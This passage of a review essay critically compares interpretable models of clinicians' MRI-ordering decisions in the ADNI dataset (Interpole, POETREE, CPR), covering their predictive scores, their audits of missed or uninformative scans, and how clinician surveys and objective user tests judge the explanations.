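Pace and colleagues looked for similar lapses with POETREE, their decision-tree method. In 8.4% of visits, the tree gave a probability of at least 90% to a scan that did not take place. They estimate that 6.7% of patients were investigated late, and note that this is close to Interpole's 6.5%. But both methods used nearly the same patients and the same gaps in scanning, so the agreement is not independent evidence of medical error. Some missed scans would also be expected even if the tree's forecasts were perfectly calibrated, because a 90% forecast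 should be wrong one time in ten.

### Scans that changed little

For the other audit, Hüyük and colleagues call a scan uninformative if it changed the modelled belief very little and no other result could have changed it much. They set the threshold at half a standard deviation below the average change. For example, if the average change were 0.30 and the standard deviation 0.20, the threshold would be 0.20. A scan that moved the belief by 0.05 would then count as uninformative unless a different result could have moved it by 0.20 or more.

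"Explaining by Imitating" judged 19% of scans uninformative, and 26% among patients with signs of MCI or dementia at the first visit. It suggests the rate may be higher for these patients because clinicians monitor them more closely. But ADNI's plan already included the MCI group's extra visit at 18 months.

The 19% is also hard to interpret as a measure of waste because the threshold depends on the other scans in the dataset. If every scan became twice as informative, the threshold would double too. If the changes followed a bell curve, about 31% of them would fall below the threshold however useful the scans were, though the check on other possible results would then remove some.

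The schedule is less of a problem for this finding than for the one about late diagnoses, because we can ask how much a scan adds regardless of who ordered it. The finding describes how much information hippocampal volume adds to the cognitive score in this fitted model. It does not show that anyone wasted money, because ADNI scanned people to measure how their brains changed over time, and a scan that confirms an expected change is useful for that.

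### Predicting the scans

Hüyük and colleagues argue that Interpole's readable form reduces its accuracy little, if at all. Their main evidence is action matching, which measures how well a model predicts whether each scan took place. Interpole's AUROC was 0.60, compared with 0.61 for a recurrent neural network and 0.51 to 0.54 for the other methods that model beliefs.

Pace and colleagues later reran Interpole on 1,625 ADNI patients. It scored 0.44, while POETREE scored 0.62. Interpole's score is below chance, but with a margin of error of 0.04, it may be no worse than chance. Pace and colleagues do not explain why it fell from 0.60. Different runs may have stopped at different local maxima.

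*Contextualized Policy Recovery* (CPR; Deuschel, Ellington and colleagues, 2024) takes a hybrid approach. A recurrent network reads the patient's earlier visits and produces the coefficients of a small logistic regression, which predicts whether the clinician orders a scan from the current score and the previous scan result. A reader can see how each input affects the prediction at a given patient's visit, but not how the network arrived at the coefficients.

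"Explaining by Imitating" compared CPR with two simpler methods. One fitted a single logistic regression for all patients and visits. The other fitted a separate regression for every combination of earlier results at each visit.

| Method | AUROC in Hüyük and colleagues | AUROC in Pace and colleagues | AUROC in Deuschel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpole | 0.60 | 0.44 | – |
| POETREE | – | 0.62 | – |
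| Single logistic regression | – | – | 0.66 |
| Separate regressions | – | – | 0.71 |
| CPR | – | – | 0.72 |
| Recurrent network | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.72 |

Scores from different columns are not strictly comparable. Deuschel and colleagues used the original preprocessing code but ended up with 1,605 patients, and they copied the earlier scores for Interpole and POETREE instead of rerunning those methods. POETREE and CPR also take the current visit's CDR-SB as input when predicting the scan, while Interpole does not.

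Other differences must matter too, because Pace and colleagues got 0.53 from a simple tree without any patient history, while the single logistic regression got 0.66 from what should be the same two inputs. So we can't conclude from 0.66 and 0.60 that logistic regression would beat Interpole in a fair test.

The recurrent network is a more revealing comparison because it appears in all three papers. Interpole matched a network that scored 0.61, but Deuschel and colleagues got 0.72 from a similar one. The original comparison therefore shows that Interpole lost little accuracy relative to a weak baseline, but not that it captured most of what the records could predict.

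The Brier scores (lower is better) are not reassuring either. Scans seem to have happened at about three-quarters of visits, judging by the precision-recall scores of models that were otherwise close to chance. Predicting a 75% chance of a scan at every visit would give a Brier score of about 0.19. Interpole scored 0.17 in the original test, with a margin of 0.05, and 0.19 in the rerun.

The separate regressions did almost as well as CPR, and Deuschel and colleagues take this to mean that the task has few features and a simple, checklist-like logic. The schedule could also explain the result, because these regressions take into account which visit they are predicting and a recurrent network can learn to count visits. Both could therefore learn a rule such as "no scan at six months".

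But the schedule may not explain everything. Adding age and gender raised CPR's AUROC to 0.763, and its results showed that patients over 70 were less likely to have a scan. That might reflect clinical judgement, but older people may also be more likely to have a pacemaker or to find a long scan difficult.

### Three explanations of the same scans

The explanation for the scans also differs among the three methods. Interpole's typical deteriorating patient got a scan at every visit as the modelled belief moved from MCI towards dementia. Pace and colleagues describe a similar patient, with a small hippocampus and a score that worsens from questionable impairment to dementia. POETREE predicts scans for this patient until the score reaches the dementia range, and none after that. It also predicts no further scans for a patient whose first visit clearly indicates dementia.

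The results from CPR partly match those from POETREE. Deuschel and colleagues found that a high CDR-SB at either of the first two visits lowered the chance of a scan, and both groups explain that a scan adds little once dementia is clear. But the results differ on the hippocampus. In POETREE, a small hippocampus is a reason to scan again while the diagnosis is uncertain, and a healthy patient with an average one needs no further scan. In CPR, a large hippocampus makes another scan more likely, and a small one makes it less likely because it already points to dementia.

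Either account could describe good medicine. A doctor might repeat a scan to follow a shrinking hippocampus, or skip it because the diagnosis is already clear. So if an explanation sounds sensible to a clinician, that is weak evidence that it is right.

In the comparison by Pace and colleagues, Interpole did not capture the drop in scans after a dementia diagnosis, although a straight decision boundary can represent that drop.

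Timing may be part of the reason. When a patient's score first reaches the dementia range, POETREE can use it at once to predict that there will be no scan. Interpole has to predict from the previous visit's belief, which may still be near MCI. Timing cannot explain Interpole's failure with a patient whose score was in the dementia range from the start, because the belief could already have moved to the dementia corner by the second visit. The fitting procedure may have found a poor solution, which would also be consistent with the AUROC of 0.44.

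A simple baseline would help settle how much any of these explanations is worth. Researchers could predict each scan from the month of the visit and the phase of the study alone, with no information about the patient's health. If this baseline predicted scans as well as CPR does, there would be little left for a clinician's beliefs to explain.

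## What clinicians said about the explanations

A model that predicts scans well is still a poor explanation if clinicians can't understand it. Hüyük and colleagues therefore asked nine clinicians from the United States, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and China to compare Interpole's pictures with other ways of presenting the same material. Pace and colleagues later surveyed five clinicians about several models, including Interpole and their own POETREE.

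### Two multiple-choice questions

The nine clinicians first saw a short presentation on the ADNI records, reward functions, beliefs and the triangle. Hüyük and colleagues did not mention their paper or say which method was theirs. They then gave the clinicians two hypotheses and asked, for each one, which representation expressed it most easily.

The first question was about one patient's history. Option A showed only the latest action and results, option B showed the full list of actions and results, and option C showed the path of the modelled belief across the triangle. All nine clinicians chose C. The second question compared two policies fitted to the ADNI records, one expressed as a reward function and the other as decision boundaries. Seven chose the boundaries, and the two who chose the reward function left no comments.

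If the nine clinicians had picked at random, all of them would have chosen option C in about one of every 20,000 surveys. At least seven would have chosen the boundaries in about 9% of surveys, so the preference for boundaries could be luck.

The first result is not due to chance, but the clinicians may have been responding more to the visual format than to the beliefs it showed. Clinician 2 wrote, "I always prefer pictures to tables", and Clinician 1 said much the same about diagrams. A chart of the patient's CDR-SB scores over time, with the scans marked on it, would have been a fairer comparison.

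Clinician 4 gave a better reason for choosing the triangle. The full list looked more like the electronic records doctors are used to, but only the triangle included an interpretation of the test results. That is an advantage, but it also adds a risk that a list of scores doesn't have, because the interpretation can be wrong.

### Reading the triangle

Several clinicians liked the triangle but weren't sure how to read it. Clinician 1 found it confusing at first and asked how the points were computed. Clinician 4 did not know how to interpret the scale along the sides. Clinician 3 asked where the decision boundary came from and whether it always had to be parallel to one of the sides.

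The angle of a decision boundary in the triangle shows which probabilities the decision depends on. If the boundary is parallel to a side, the decision depends only on the probability of the state at the opposite corner. At any other angle, it depends on the balance between states. In the invented example from the first section, the clinician compared the probability of MCI with that of good health, so the boundary is at right angles to the side joining those two corners. Someone could pick the triangle as the best picture without being able to tell these cases apart.

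Clinician 9 chose Interpole's picture both times but also criticised it in the most detail. The clinician said it showed most clearly how the diagnosis changed after the scan, but conveyed the least data. The side joining "normal" to "dementia" also seemed to show patients going straight from one to the other, when it is more natural to think of them passing through MCI.

Strictly, that is a misreading. A point halfway along that side represents a clinician who has ruled out MCI and thinks the other two diagnoses equally likely, not a patient halfway to dementia. But the clinicians surveyed by Pace and colleagues made the same complaint, so the picture seems easy to misread. Interpole also allows the direct route, because the fitted transition function can give a healthy patient some chance of having dementia six months later. A researcher who thought this impossible could set that chance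 to zero.

Clinician 9's other objection, that cognition is a continuum and the three diagnoses are "stations on a spectrum rather than discrete states", is harder to answer. Suppose one patient has had conflicting results, and the clinician thinks health and MCI equally likely. Another patient has had thorough tests, which all place him on the borderline between the two. A further test could settle the first case but would add little to the second. If the model represents both patients as 50% healthy and 50% MCI, they occupy the same point in the triangle, and Interpole must give them the same chance of a scan.

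Clinicians in the later survey agreed that patients often fall on a continuum, but also said that sorting them into stages matches how doctors think. They added that more complicated sets of states would be hard to draw. With four states, for instance, the triangle becomes a tetrahedron.

### What a scan is for

Clinician 7 rejected the first question's hypothesis that the MRI scan had made the diagnosis of MCI more likely or more apparent. In this clinician's view, the CDR-SB score had already revealed the condition when it reached 3.0 at month 24, after a series of worsening scores. Doctors order an MRI mainly to exclude other causes, including ones that need surgery. Clinician 7 still chose the triangle as the best expression of "your (false) hypothesis".

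Current guidance largely supports the clinical point. NICE, the body that writes clinical guidelines for the health service in England, recommends structural imaging (MRI or CT) to rule out reversible causes of cognitive decline and to help identify the type of dementia, unless the dementia is well established and its type is clear. It also warns against ruling out Alzheimer's disease from these scans alone. In the United States, the Alzheimer's Association likewise describes brain scans and laboratory tests as ways to look for conditions that may contribute to the impairment.

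Buchert (2025), in *Visual rating of brain atrophy in structural MRI*, calls exclusion the traditional aim of MRI but notes that many studies have used it to detect neurodegenerative diseases and tell them apart. Anzai and Minoshima (2025), in *The role of brain MR and FDG-PET*, list four things radiologists should assess: the regional pattern of brain shrinkage, damage from poor blood supply, signs of normal pressure hydrocephalus (a build-up of fluid), and traces of small bleeds. A small hippocampus is therefore relevant evidence, but only part of what a doctor wants from a scan.

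Interpole uses only the size of the hippocampus from the scan, and none of its states represents a treatable cause. Suppose a doctor orders an MRI to check for bleeding around the brain because a patient who recently fell has become confused. If the scan shows no bleeding and the hippocampus is the expected size, the modelled belief hardly changes. By the standard that Hüyük and colleagues apply to ADNI, the scan could count as uninformative, even though it ruled out bleeding.

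New drugs that remove amyloid, a protein that accumulates in Alzheimer's disease, have added a reason to scan. According to a Belgian expert consensus, *Biomarker‐Based Diagnosis and Care Pathways for Alzheimer's Disease*, patients need a scan before treatment to check eligibility and further scans to monitor side effects. If researchers fitted Interpole with the same three states to the records of a clinic that prescribes these drugs, it would have to attribute the safety scans to beliefs about the diagnosis.

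Clinician 7 also guessed that a slight worsening in the score had prompted this patient's MRI. That would be plausible in ordinary practice, but ADNI scanned people on a schedule, so the guess may be as mistaken as the hypothesis it was meant to replace. The point about the series of scores is stronger, because Interpole uses only three score bands and cannot detect a gradual worsening within one of them. A doctor reading the raw scores would see it.

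### Scores out of ten

Pace and colleagues asked five practising UK clinicians of differing seniority to score how well they could understand each model's decision-making process. The clinicians saw a short presentation and did not know which method the researchers had proposed.

Clinicians gave 9.3 out of 10 to a static decision tree, which uses no patient history beyond the latest score and previous scan. They gave POETREE 8.3, Interpole 7.3 and a recurrent neural network 0.3. The network was unlikely to score well because, for that model, Pace and colleagues represented each patient's history as eight unlabelled numbers per visit.

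The clinicians said the flow chart in POETREE was the closest to their own approach of eliminating possible diagnoses, tests or treatments step by step. They also found the value of a test easy to follow when the model expressed it as an expected change in the patient. They thought reward functions and belief updates were less faithful to medical thinking. Their main reservation about POETREE was its numerical summary of earlier visits.

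Pace and colleagues acknowledge that they would need more participants for a reliable result. Five whole-number scores cannot average 9.3, so either some clinicians gave fractional scores or fewer than five scored the models. Three clinicians giving whole-number scores could produce all four averages.

A high score also doesn't show that a model describes the behaviour well, since a model that leaves out most of what influences a decision is easy to understand. The static tree, which the clinicians understood best, predicted scans barely better than chance and worse than the network that almost nobody understood.

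### Liking, understanding and truth

A clinician may like a picture, be able to predict the model's decisions from it, or be looking at an accurate description of the person whose decisions it describes, but none of these guarantees the others. Hüyük and colleagues measured something close to liking by asking which picture best suited a given statement, and Clinician 7 shows that a clinician can choose a picture to suit a statement they think is false. Pace and colleagues measured how well clinicians felt they understood each model. Neither group asked clinicians to predict anything.

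Still, both groups did more than is usual in this field. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 74 papers on explaining reinforcement learning, only 16 of which included user studies. Its own experiment shows why users' sense that they understand an explanation is a poor substitute for testing their understanding.

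Researchers trained four agents to play the video game Ms. Pac-Man, each with a different goal, such as eating dots or losing a life as fast as possible. They then showed 100 people explanations of the agents' decisions and asked which goal each agent was pursuing. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Explanation | Correct answers | Self-rated understanding (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
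| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of the agent's future rewards | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action in words | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Image highlighting what influenced the action | 22.5% | 3.23 |

People felt they understood the description of the next action almost as well as the video, but with the description they were right about half as often. When they were very confident in an answer based on it, they were right only 21% of the time. The participants were members of the public who answered four questions per explanation, and some found the task confusing. Clinicians might judge their own understanding better. Even so, the one-point gap between POETREE and Interpole is weak evidence that POETREE would help a clinician predict more decisions.

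### Testing whether clinicians can use the picture

In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue that ratings capture only users' opinions, and they list tests with right and wrong answers. For example, users can be asked to predict the agent's next action from the explanation, or to say what would have to change for the agent to act differently. In the ADNI example, a clinician might have to say which CDR-SB result would have led the model to predict no scan at the next visit.

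If such a test of Interpole marks the current belief on the triangle, the clinician can predict the next action just by seeing which side of the line it is on. A proper test would give the clinician the patient's scores and scans and ask them to work out where the belief goes. The questions about how the points are computed suggest that many would struggle to do this. The researcher would also need to balance the cases, because most ADNI visits included a scan and someone who always answered "scan" would do well.

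*ReShap* (2026) tests whether people can work out by hand what an Atari-playing agent will do, given a situation and a readable version of the agent's policy. In another task, participants watch clips of the agents and rate how much they trust them, so the study measures trust separately from comprehension.

Researchers can estimate some of this without recruiting anyone. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) use the time a computer takes to work out an action as a proxy for the effort of following one decision, and the size of the policy's code as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy. Trees were faster than neural networks, but a small network could be smaller than a tree, so no type of policy was always the most readable.

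Interpole is demanding by the first standard. With three states, updating the belief after one visit takes twelve multiplications and three divisions, and the result must then be compared with the boundary. POETREE's trees for ADNI were about three questions deep on average. Pace and colleagues report that POETREE predicted all the test decisions in under a second, while Interpole took about 26 seconds. But Kohler and colleagues warn against comparing raw times, because they depend on how each program is written. Kohler and colleagues therefore translate every policy into the same simple step-by-step code before comparing them.

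None of these measures would show whether the modelled beliefs are true. Towers and colleagues could mark answers right or wrong because they had set the agents' goals themselves. Researchers could do the same with Interpole's simulated doctors by showing clinicians the fitted belief paths for the doctors in DIAG and BIAS and asking which doctor trusts the test too much.

The most direct way to check the model against real doctors would be to have them write down their probabilities for health, MCI and dementia before each decision about a scan, then compare these with the fitted beliefs. Stated probabilities don't perfectly reflect why a doctor acts, but a large mismatch would count against the model. Neither Hüyük and colleagues nor Pace and colleagues consulted the clinicians whose decisions they modelled. In ADNI, many of those clinicians might have said that the scan was done because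 it was scheduled.
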